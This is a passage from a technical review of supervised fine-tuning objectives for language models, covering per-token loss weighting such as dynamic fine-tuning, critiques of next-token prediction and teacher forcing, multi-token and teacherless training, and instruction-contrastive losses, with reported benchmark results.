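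Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, used a prompt weight of 0.2 for a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, citing Chatterjee and colleagues' results, and did not test other weights. Three of his runs that used the same recipe and differed only in random seed scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. The last fourteen versions of the model, covering every recipe he had tried in that period, ranged from 75 to 82.

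Larger models may vary less between seeds. Huerta-Enochian and Ko saw little variation in their initial experiments and used a single seed for the rest. But Teke's result is a reason to distrust small gains from single runs, including many of those in the 525-model comparison. With the same number of runs, Chatterjee and colleagues could have tested seven settings with five seeds each on every combination of model and dataset, making it much easier to separate the effect of the weights from chance.

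## Does it help to weight the response tokens differently?

Chatterjee and colleagues gave every response token in a training run the same weight. Other researchers weight each response token separately, usually according to the probability the model already assigns it. In the best-known method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the weight is that probability. Its inventors presented SFT as a distorted form of RL. DFT nearly doubled a model's score in some mathematics experiments, but there is much less evidence that it helps models follow instructions.

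### SFT written as an RL gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters. For a prompt $q$ with the reference response $y^*$, the gradient of the SFT loss is $-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid q)$. In RL, the model samples a response $y$ and receives a reward $r(y)$, and the gradient is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\right]$$

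Three steps turn the SFT gradient into this form:

1. Write it as a sum over all possible responses, multiplying each term by $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$, which is 1 for the reference response and 0 for any other.
2. Multiply and divide each term by $p_\theta(y\mid q)$, the model's probability for that response.
3. Replace the sum, which now weights each response by its probability, with an average over responses sampled from the model.

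The result is

$$-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid q) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y\mid q)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\right]$$

SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward of $1/p$ for an exact copy of the reference response and 0 for anything else, where $p$ is the model's probability for the reference response. Wu and colleagues argue that the factor $1/p$ is a major reason why SFT generalizes poorly. It grows without limit as $p$ falls, so unlikely responses dominate the training. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation and calls the effect "gradient explosion".

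The equation is correct, but the word "explosion" is misleading because the factor $1/p$ cancels the probability of sampling the response. In the earlier translation example, the model gave "Le chien court" a probability of 0.36, so the factor is 2.78 and their product is 1. At a probability of 0.0001, the factor is 10,000, but the model would sample the response only once in 10,000 attempts. SFT doesn't sample, so each example has a weight of 1. The push on a reference token's raw score is $1-p$, which can't exceed 1.

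SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Whether this is a fault depends on why those tokens are unlikely. Some are errors or arbitrary choices of wording, and *InfoSFT* (2026) points out that even a correct response may be unlikely when many others would also be acceptable. But an unlikely token may also be what the model needs to learn.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

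Wu and colleagues cancel the factor $1/p$ by multiplying the loss by $p$. The probability of a whole response is too small for this to work well. If a model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.9, the response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. They therefore apply the weight to each token separately:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the reference token at position $t$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the software to treat the weight as a constant when it calculates the gradient. For one token, the gradient is

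$$-p_t\cdot\frac{1}{p_t}\nabla_\theta p_t = -\nabla_\theta p_t$$

This is also the gradient of the simpler loss $1-p_t$, so DFT maximizes the probability of each reference token rather than its logarithm, as the ordinary loss does. Without the stop-gradient, minimizing $-p_t\log p_t$ would make any reference token with a probability below about 0.37 less likely.

The two losses push on the raw score of a reference token as follows:

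| Probability of the reference token | Ordinary loss, $1-p$ | DFT, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The ordinary loss produces a gradient about ten times as large on the logit of a token with probability 0.01 as on that of a token with probability 0.9. DFT reverses the order, and its gradient is about nine times as large for the token at 0.9.

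Weighting each token separately also weakens the link to RL. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses, as their derivation suggests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.75% on five math benchmarks, slightly below its untuned score of 15.92%. With token weights, it averaged 31.58%. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) does the derivation for single tokens and finds a factor of $1/p$ for SFT and 1 for DFT. In this version, however, the reward is for reproducing the next reference token after a correct beginning, regardless of whether the finished answer is right or does what the prompt asked.

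### Results on mathematics

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from a dataset called NuminaMath-CoT. They tested each model on five math benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per question. The average accuracy was:

| Model | Untuned (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
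| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

Wu and colleagues also tuned models on the best-rated responses to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 62.2% to 54.9% after SFT but rose to 67.7% after DFT. On factual questions from Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They explain that DFT tends to reinforce answers a model already favors, which doesn't help when the model hasn't learned the facts.

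Other teams have reproduced the math gains, though not always at the same size. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.0% with the ordinary loss and 32.8% with the $1-p$ loss. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result.

Gan and colleagues found a much smaller difference on the two benchmarks they shared with Wu and colleagues:

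| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AMC23, SFT (%) | AMC23, DFT (%) | Minerva Math, SFT (%) | Minerva Math, DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 18.75 | 38.13 | 13.04 | 20.94 |
| Gan and colleagues | 31.25 | 36.40 | 23.99 | 23.75 |

The DFT scores are similar in the two papers, but SFT scored far higher in Gan and colleagues' experiment than in the other paper. Part of DFT's apparent advantage may therefore come from a weak SFT run or from differences in scoring.

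The benefit may also depend on the length of training. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on math, the $1-p$ loss beat the ordinary loss by 3.5 points after one pass over the data, 0.4 after three and 1.4 after four. The ordinary loss's scores rose and fell between passes, so these differences are rough, but testing after a single pass seems to exaggerate the benefit.

### Where the gains stop

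Li and colleagues put both losses into one family:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log p$. At $\alpha=1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The size of the gradient on a reference token's score is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ reduces the gradient more for unlikely tokens.

They argue that the best choice depends on how well pretraining covered the subject. To estimate this, they measured the average probability a model gave to the reference tokens before tuning. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

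| Task | Average probability before tuning | Score, ordinary loss (%) | Score, $1-p$ loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Words drawn in text characters | about 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.00 |

On the drawn words, Qwen2.5-7B got 35.2% exactly right with the ordinary loss and none with the $1-p$ loss. The size of this gap is unreliable, because Wang and colleagues got only 0.78% on similar puzzles with the same model and the ordinary loss. But the formula makes it clear why the $1-p$ loss fails here. When the reference tokens all start near a probability of 0.01, it produces almost no gradient for learning them.

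Other experiments suggest that the math gains come mainly from ignoring unlikely tokens. With DeepSeekMath-7B, Li and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but left out tokens with a probability below 0.2. This raised the average from 11.1% to 18.7%, almost as high as the 19.1% from $1-p$. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B even did better when trained on only the 10% of tokens to which it already gave the highest probability than with ordinary SFT on all tokens. A model can learn little from such tokens, so these gains probably come from bringing out abilities acquired in pretraining, as in the response-tuning experiments.

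The $1-p$ loss works poorly on long written-out reasoning, even in mathematics. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on solutions with average lengths of 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The $1-p$ loss did better than the ordinary loss on the shortest solutions, but on the longest ones its results dropped steeply while those of the ordinary loss kept improving.

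The longest solutions contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which introduce a check or a change of approach. Yu and colleagues argue that these shifts are hard to predict and that the $1-p$ loss doesn't train them strongly enough. After training on these solutions with $1-p$, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer on average, compared with roughly 13,000–14,000 with the ordinary loss. With $1-p$, the models may not have learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, so tuning each separately might narrow the gap.

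### Other ways to change the loss

Importance-weighted SFT uses the loss $-w\log p$ and computes the weight $w$ using a separate reference model. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it beat DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average of 39.6% against 37.2%, but did worse on the other four models.

Proximal SFT limits how far an update can move the model. Li and colleagues describe it as using the clipping rule of PPO, a common RL algorithm. If $r$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model, and the reward is always 1, this rule maximizes

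$$\min(r,\,1+\varepsilon)$$

Each token starts with its ordinary gradient but stops contributing once its probability has risen by the fraction $\varepsilon$. It can contribute again after the software updates the copy. Proximal SFT limits large changes this way without giving unlikely tokens less weight from the start. Gan and colleagues found no consistent benefit in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Proximal SFT scored below ordinary SFT on five of six tests.

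*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT optimizes a closer approximation to an RL objective than SFT does. Its own method, as *PriFT* (2026) describes it, adds a penalty to the DFT loss for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the pretrained one:

$$-\mathrm{sg}(p)\log p+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Gan and colleagues' tests, this method beat DFT on five of six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lost to it on five of six with the 1.5B model.

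*One-Token Rollout* (2025) samples several tokens from the model at each position. It can then penalize the ones that differ from the reference token, including valid alternatives. Without the penalty, the method is equivalent to DFT on average.

Another group of methods is meant to preserve the variety of a model's answers, which DFT tends to reduce. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that if training continues long enough, DFT puts all the probability on the most common token. Suppose that 60% of good responses continue with "but" and 40% with "yet". The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives "but" a probability of 0.6, while DFT's $1-p$ loss is lowest when that probability is 1.

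GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization, is meant to prevent this kind of narrowing. Its loss for a reference token $y$ is

$$-\log p(y)+\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p^{(\beta)}}\left[\log p(v)\right]$$

where $p^{(\beta)}$ is a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that this has the same gradient as $-\beta\log p^{(\beta)}(y)$. In effect, training fits the sharpened copy to the data, so the model itself can remain less certain.

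GEM does the opposite of DFT in one respect, because it trains less on tokens the model already predicts well and keeps training on unlikely ones. If $\beta=0.5$ and only one other token competes with the reference token, GEM reduces the push on the reference token from 0.1 to 0.012 when its probability is 0.9, but leaves the push close to 1 when its probability is 0.01. Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM with an extra weight for poorly predicted tokens and trained models on Alpaca's instructions, among other data. They report more varied answers of similar quality.

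Two papers from 2026 place many of these methods in a common framework. Xie and colleagues describe each loss by the distribution it moves the model toward:

$$Q=\gamma\,\delta_y+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\pi}$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all the probability on the reference token, $\gamma$ is the trust placed in that token, and $\tilde{\pi}$ distributes the rest. SFT sets $\gamma=1$. DFT sets $\gamma=p$ and uses the model's current predictions for $\tilde{\pi}$. Methods that keep a model close to its starting point use a reference model for $\tilde{\pi}$. Xie and colleagues' version uses guidance from a teacher model and did best in all ten reasoning settings they tested.

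Wang and colleagues use Li and colleagues' family but let $\alpha$ vary with the model's certainty:

$$\alpha=\sum_v p(v)^2$$

This sum over the vocabulary is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when many tokens share it. The method, DEFT, therefore behaves like the ordinary loss when the model is uncertain and like DFT when it is confident. In mathematics, DEFT performed about as well as $1-p$. On the drawn words, where $1-p$ failed completely, Qwen2.5-7B got 43% right with DEFT.

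### Do these losses improve instruction following?

Most of these results concern mathematics, medicine, programming or factual knowledge. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report IFEval or IFBench scores in their main results. Wang and colleagues trained one model on part of the Tülu 3 instruction data, but tested it on knowledge and mathematics.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on general instruction data and compared the two losses with AlpacaEval 2. The ordinary loss did better for the smallest model and $1-p$ did better for the largest, but this comparison doesn't show whether the largest model also obeyed more of the specific requirements in its instructions. On instructions in languages with little training data, the ordinary loss did better for both models tested.

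Whether a model has to use the instruction still depends on the data, whatever the weights. In the Sokoban experiment with fixed names for the moves, ignoring the names would not have raised the loss under $1-p$ either, while random names penalize a model that ignores the instruction under both losses.

DFT might also make unusual instructions harder to learn. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests for a letter want the usual "Dear" and five ask for no greeting. A model that hasn't learned to tell them apart gives "Dear" a probability of 0.95 and the other opening 0.05. The total push from each group is:

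| Loss | From 95 usual requests | From 5 unusual requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 |
| DFT | 95 × 0.0475 = 4.51 | 5 × 0.0475 = 0.24 |

Under the ordinary loss, the gradients from the two groups of requests cancel out, and the model can lower the loss further only by using the words that distinguish the groups. Under DFT, the total gradient from the usual requests is 19 times as large as that from the unusual ones. "Dear" therefore becomes even more probable, which further weakens the gradient from the unusual requests. The model could still learn the difference, but the five examples that require it provide much less training signal.

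The delay can be long. If only two tokens compete and training adjusts their raw scores directly in very small steps, raising the reference token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long with DFT as with the ordinary loss. Xie and colleagues' framework explains this by the target distribution that DFT trains toward. When the reference token has probability 0.01 and "Dear" has 0.99, the target gives them about 0.02 and 0.98, so it still favors the greeting that the user ruled out. Xie and colleagues note that a low probability can mean either that the reference token is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge SFT is supposed to teach, and that DFT treats both cases the same way.

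DEFT doesn't solve this problem. Its push on a reference token with probability 0.01 is about 0.95 if 100 tokens are equally likely, but only 0.011 if "Dear" has the remaining 0.99. Wang and colleagues deliberately suppress such "confident conflicts" because they can come from noise in the data, but an instruction that goes against the model's usual output produces the same pattern. *PriFT* describes entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which also gives less weight to tokens where the model is very certain and so carries a similar risk.

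These losses could do less harm, or even help, in some cases. A strong base model may already respond to the words "no greeting", in which case the right token isn't unlikely and DFT can reinforce it. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that $1-p$ did better as models got larger. DFT could also help with faulty data, because it favors what most of the responses do over occasional mistakes.

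Giving less weight to unlikely tokens might also preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining, including its ability to follow instructions, but the evidence is slight. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it averaged 44.1% on medical questions with $1-p$ and 43.1% with the ordinary loss.

Yu and colleagues' results on long reasoning are the closest evidence that unlikely tokens can matter, but they don't involve unusual instructions. Wu and colleagues found that the least probable tokens after DFT were mostly words such as "the" and "let", commas, and other punctuation. They suggest that models may not need to fit such tokens closely. This is plausible for a math solution, but an instruction can be about punctuation, as in IFEval's ban on commas.

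Another way to weight training examples avoids this problem by measuring whether the model succeeds at the task. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) samples two answers to each training question, estimates the success rate $\hat{p}$, and multiplies the ordinary loss on the reference response by $1-\hat{p}$. Questions the model usually gets wrong therefore have the most weight, and those it reliably gets right have almost none. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.4% with these weights and 52.2% with ordinary SFT, but the untuned model scored 56.4%. Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions. If a program can check whether the model followed an instruction, it could calculate the same weight, and an unusual instruction would keep its full weight as long as the model ignored it.

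## Does it matter that the model predicts one token at a time?

Reweighting the tokens leaves teacher forcing in place, so the model still learns from correct earlier tokens that it won't have when it writes for a user. Critics of next-token prediction complain that small errors build up as the model writes, and that teacher forcing teaches it the wrong way to produce a response. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that people often confuse these two problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

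### Errors that build up

Suppose that only one response is correct, and that a model has a probability $\epsilon$ of getting each token wrong when everything before it is right. The probability that it writes all $T$ tokens correctly is about

$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, independent of the other tokens, a 200-token response has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

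Most requests have many good responses, so departing from the reference response is often harmless and the formula overstates the danger. It applies better to prohibitions. If a user bans commas and the model has a 0.1% chance of writing one at each token, a 300-token response has a 26% chance of containing a comma.

A stronger version of the complaint is that one error makes others more likely, because the model is then continuing text unlike any it saw in training. Researchers call this exposure bias, and they usually address it by training the model partly on its own output.

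Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that both versions assume the model has learned to predict the next token well. If it has, a program that checks the text and backs up after an error may get a good response from it without any change to the training. To enforce the ban on commas, the program could block the comma token.

### What the chain rule answers

Defenders of next-token prediction often reply with the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $q$ and a response $y$,

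$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Any distribution over text, including that of carefully planned essays, can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. A large enough next-token model could therefore match any such distribution, and sampling from it one token at a time would give the same results as drawing whole responses. The model could also work out the entire response internally before it writes the first word.

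The chain rule refutes the broadest form of the first complaint, that writing one token at a time rules out planning. It doesn't refute the practical form, because real models make errors. It also doesn't refute the second complaint, because training may not find a perfect next-token model even though one exists.

### A path-finding task that training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task to test the second complaint. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must find the one that ends at a stated goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, for example:

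9→3, 7→2, 6→5, 4→9, 2→8, 4→7, 8→1, 3→6; start 4, goal 5

The answer is 4, 9, 3, 6, 5. Under teacher forcing, the model learns each step separately:

| Correct path so far | Next point | A way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Trace the path back from 5 |
| 4, 9 | 3 | Follow the only connection out of 9 |
| 4, 9, 3 | 6 | Follow the only connection out of 3 |
| 4, 9, 3, 6 | 5 | Follow the only connection out of 6 |

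Only the first step requires a decision. For each later step, the model can look up the point it has just received and copy the one that follows, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. The later points spell out the route the model should trace backward, so they could have taught it each stage of the tracing. Once the shortcut predicts them, they produce almost no gradient, and the model has to learn the whole procedure from the first step alone. A procedure with one wrong stage usually gives a wrong answer, so the model gets no partial credit for the stages it has right. With ten candidate operations for each of four stages, training would have to find the one correct combination among 10,000.

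They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, with new numbers and a new order. All three models did about as well as guessing. The results for GPT-2 Large, including two alternative kinds of training, were:

| Paths × points per path, counting the start | Guessing (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Teacherless (%) | Path written backward (%) |
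|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Further tests support their explanation. When they gave GPT-2 Large a random first step, it followed that path to the end at least 99.7% of the time, except on the graphs with 20 paths. When they gave the small transformer the correct first step, it completed even 40-point paths with few errors. The failure therefore happens at the first decision rather than through a buildup of small errors.

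They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, and it still did no better than guessing. So the first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

This failure differs from the one in Sokoban, where the names of the moves never changed and ignoring them didn't increase the loss. Here, on a graph with two paths, a model that ignores the goal has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at the first step, while a model that uses the goal has a loss of zero. The better model has the lower loss, but training doesn't find it. Instead, the models memorized the first steps of the training graphs, which brought their training accuracy to 100%.

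The last column of the table complicates the case against the next-token loss, because changing the order of the training text was enough for GPT-2 Large to solve all five kinds of graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the loss and teacher forcing but reversed the reference response, so that the model wrote the path from the goal to the start and every step had only one possible answer. Written-out reasoning that traces the path backward before the answer could have the same effect, but they note that it's unclear how to supply such reasoning for less structured tasks, such as writing a story.

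### Hiding the earlier tokens

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing the response so far with copies of a dummy token $s$:

$$L_{\text{teacherless}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid q, \underbrace{s, \dots, s}_{t-1}\big)$$

The model must predict every token of the response from the prompt alone, which is a much harder objective. In the path-finding task, GPT-2 Large learned the later points first, which suggests that it worked backward from the goal. But the small transformer learned only the simplest graphs with this objective, Mamba learned none, and GPT-2 Large failed on the graphs with 20-point paths and on those with 20 paths.

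In its pure form, the method also predicts each token independently of the others. That works when there is only one right answer. But if "Thank you" and "Many thanks" are equally good replies, a model that samples each word separately will write "Thank thanks" or "Many you" half the time.

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still receives the correct earlier tokens, but it has $k$ output layers, called heads, that predict the next $k$ tokens at once. The loss at one position is

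$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta,m}\left(y_{t+m} \mid q, y_{\le t}\right)$$

When $k=1$, this is the ordinary loss. In the example above, the second head must predict 3 when it has received only 4, so it can't follow the connection out of 9.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small models on graphs with two five-point paths. With the ordinary loss, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. With one extra head and 500,000 examples, accuracy reached 100%. At test time, all the models wrote one token at a time using the first head, so the improvement came entirely from training, and writing one token at a time had not caused the failure.

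They then changed the graph so that the path branched at every point before the goal, which made the shortcut useless. Models trained with the ordinary loss began to learn, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so it has some advantage beyond blocking the shortcut. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4% with the ordinary loss to 87.5% with seven heads. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle similar to the card game in the rule-change experiments, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

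*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token prediction methods made models significantly worse at predicting the next token.

### Tasks with many right answers

The path-finding task has one correct answer. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four tasks with many correct answers, as simple stand-ins for creative work. In each, a model has to produce valid examples that weren't in its training data. One task is modeled on wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question.

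In their version, each training example names two children and then their shared parent, drawn from a hidden family graph. The natural method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. Under teacher forcing, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent without learning to choose one in advance. It then has to learn which children go together pair by pair, which for 10 parents with 100 children each means learning about 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 parent-child links.

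Nagarajan and colleagues tuned Gemma 2B, a Google model, with either the ordinary loss or a mixture of the ordinary and teacherless losses. They scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Models trained with the mixture scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on the two that involve a hidden graph, even though the researchers had chosen a learning rate that suited the ordinary loss. The models trained with the ordinary loss failed mostly by repeating training examples.

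These results show only that the ordinary loss needs more data to teach the tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. The teacherless loss helped a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters much less or not at all. In a more realistic test, the researchers tuned GPT-2 models to summarize news articles. At equal quality, the larger models' summaries were slightly more varied with the teacherless loss on one dataset, but the difference wasn't always noticeable on the other.

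### Predicting a representation

Another proposal keeps next-token prediction and adds a second target inside the model. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, adapted the idea from computer vision, where models learn to predict a numerical representation of an image instead of its pixels. Their method needs two versions of the same content, such as a description of a text pattern and the code that matches it. The loss is

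$$L_{\text{LLM-JEPA}} = L_{\text{next-token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{text})),\, \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the model's internal representation of a passage, $\mathrm{Pred}$ uses the text's representation to predict the code's, $d$ measures the distance between the prediction and the real one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged over five runs, were:

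| Task | Ordinary loss (%) | LLM-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns, NL-RX-SYNTH | 57.29 | 71.46 |
| Text patterns, NL-RX-TURK | 22.49 | 30.94 |
| School math, GSM8K | 32.36 | 36.36 |
| Database queries, Spider | 47.52 | 50.55 |

In one pair of runs on the first task, the model trained with the ordinary loss reached 52% accuracy and the one trained with LLM-JEPA reached 71%, although their next-token losses were similar. This is another case in which models with similar average losses perform very differently.

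The gains are smaller for models that already do well. OLMo-2-7B improved only from 87.26% to 87.75% on the first task. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero chose the best of several settings for the new term, which favors their method. Training with the new term also takes about three times as much computation.

The added term can't replace the next-token loss. Without the next-token loss, the model produced only empty output. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) explains that the next-token loss determines which words to write, while the added term gives more structure to representations that are already well formed. A follow-up, *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026), cautions that closely aligned representations don't necessarily lead to accurate predictions. It reports better results when the model also trains on stored earlier examples.

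### Did anyone measure instruction following?

None of the experiments on path-finding, open-ended tasks or LLM-JEPA measured instruction following. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it's unclear whether the failure they found occurs in ordinary text generation, and they tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large.

A direct comparison comes from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 15,011 examples in four ways, 12,000 of them from an instruction-following dataset, and ran IFEval once for each:

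| Training | IFEval prompts fully obeyed (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token | 70.24 |
| Multi-token | 70.06 |
| Medusa, another multi-head method | 69.32 |
| Dual-MTP | 72.46 |

The model trained with ordinary multi-token prediction followed one fewer of the 541 IFEval prompts than the next-token model. The model trained with Dual-MTP, Jiang and colleagues' own method, which also trains the heads with some of the earlier tokens hidden at random, followed 12 more, which could be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because the three multi-token models wrote several tokens at a time, accepting any proposed token among the model's five most probable. Jiang and colleagues note that errors still build up when a model writes in blocks, since each block depends on the ones before it. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also uses IFEval prompts, but it reports how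 much faster a multi-token model answers them, which is up to 2.39 times.

There is little direct evidence, so the rest is inference from how the failures work. Neither complaint explains the Sokoban result, because the reference response was a single move, which left almost no earlier text to reveal and little room for errors to build up. Predicting more tokens at once wouldn't have helped, because the names of the moves would still have been the same in every prompt.

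The path-finding failure is more likely to matter when an instruction makes an early word depend on later ones. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) gives the example of asking a model how many words its response contains. To answer correctly, the model has to determine the whole response before it writes the number. Writing a draft first avoids the problem, as reversing the path does, because the words the model needs to count are already written.

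A milder form of the shortcut may be common. When a user asks for an answer in French and the reference response begins in French, the model can predict from those first words that the next word will be French, without using the request. Nearly all the training in obeying that instruction then comes from the first few words of the response. Unlike the first step of the path, the first French word needs no planning, because the prompt specifies the language. Teacher forcing therefore probably slows the learning of such instructions but doesn't prevent it.

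## Can the loss itself reward a model for using the instruction?

Predicting several tokens at once still scores each response under a single instruction. A more direct remedy is to score the same response under two instructions and train the model to give the response a higher probability under the instruction it fits.

The 300-token letter without a greeting shows why this might help. Suppose the model gives the letter's first token a probability of 0.5 when the request rules out a greeting and 0.05 when it asks for one, and each of the other 299 tokens has the same probability under both requests. The letter's two log-probabilities then differ by ln(0.5 / 0.05), or 2.303 nats, all from the first token. For a model that ignores the instruction, the difference would be exactly zero. By contrast, a failure at that token barely changes the average next-token loss.

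Researchers have built several losses around comparisons of this kind, but not all of them compare instructions that differ in meaning.

### Predicting the instruction from the answer

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, trained T5 models to work backward, producing the instruction $I$ from the input $x$ and an answer. With $a$ for the correct answer and $a'$ for a wrong one, the loss is

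$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(I_t \mid x, a, I_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda\sum_t \log\left(1 - p_\theta(I_t \mid x, a', I_{<t})\right)$$

The second sum is an unlikelihood loss, which penalizes the model for giving a token a high probability. The penalty is 0.105 when the probability is 0.1 and 2.303 when it is 0.9. Suppose the input is a hostile film review and the instruction is "Is this review positive?" Training makes the instruction more probable after the answer "no" and less probable after "yes". To use the model, a program tries each permitted answer and picks the one that makes the instruction most probable.

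Bayes' rule shows what this rewards:

$$p(I \mid x, a) = \frac{p(a \mid I, x)\; p(I \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

The term $p(I \mid x)$ is the same for every answer, and $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability an ideal model would give the answer without seeing the instruction. The method therefore favors the answer whose probability the instruction raises most. An answer gains no advantage from being likely under any instruction.

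The second sum was essential, because without it the models gave the instruction a high probability whether or not the answer was right. Even with it, the loss compares two answers to the same instruction rather than comparing two instructions. If every film review comes with the same question, a model can learn that "yes" is wrong for a hostile review, without learning what the question means.

Ye and colleagues trained on 20 of T0's datasets and tested on tasks left out of training. The average scores were:

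| Test | T0 3B | Ordinary loss 3B | Flipped 3B | T0 11B | Flipped 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 BIG-bench tasks | 42.6 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| 14 other English tasks | 46.2 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |

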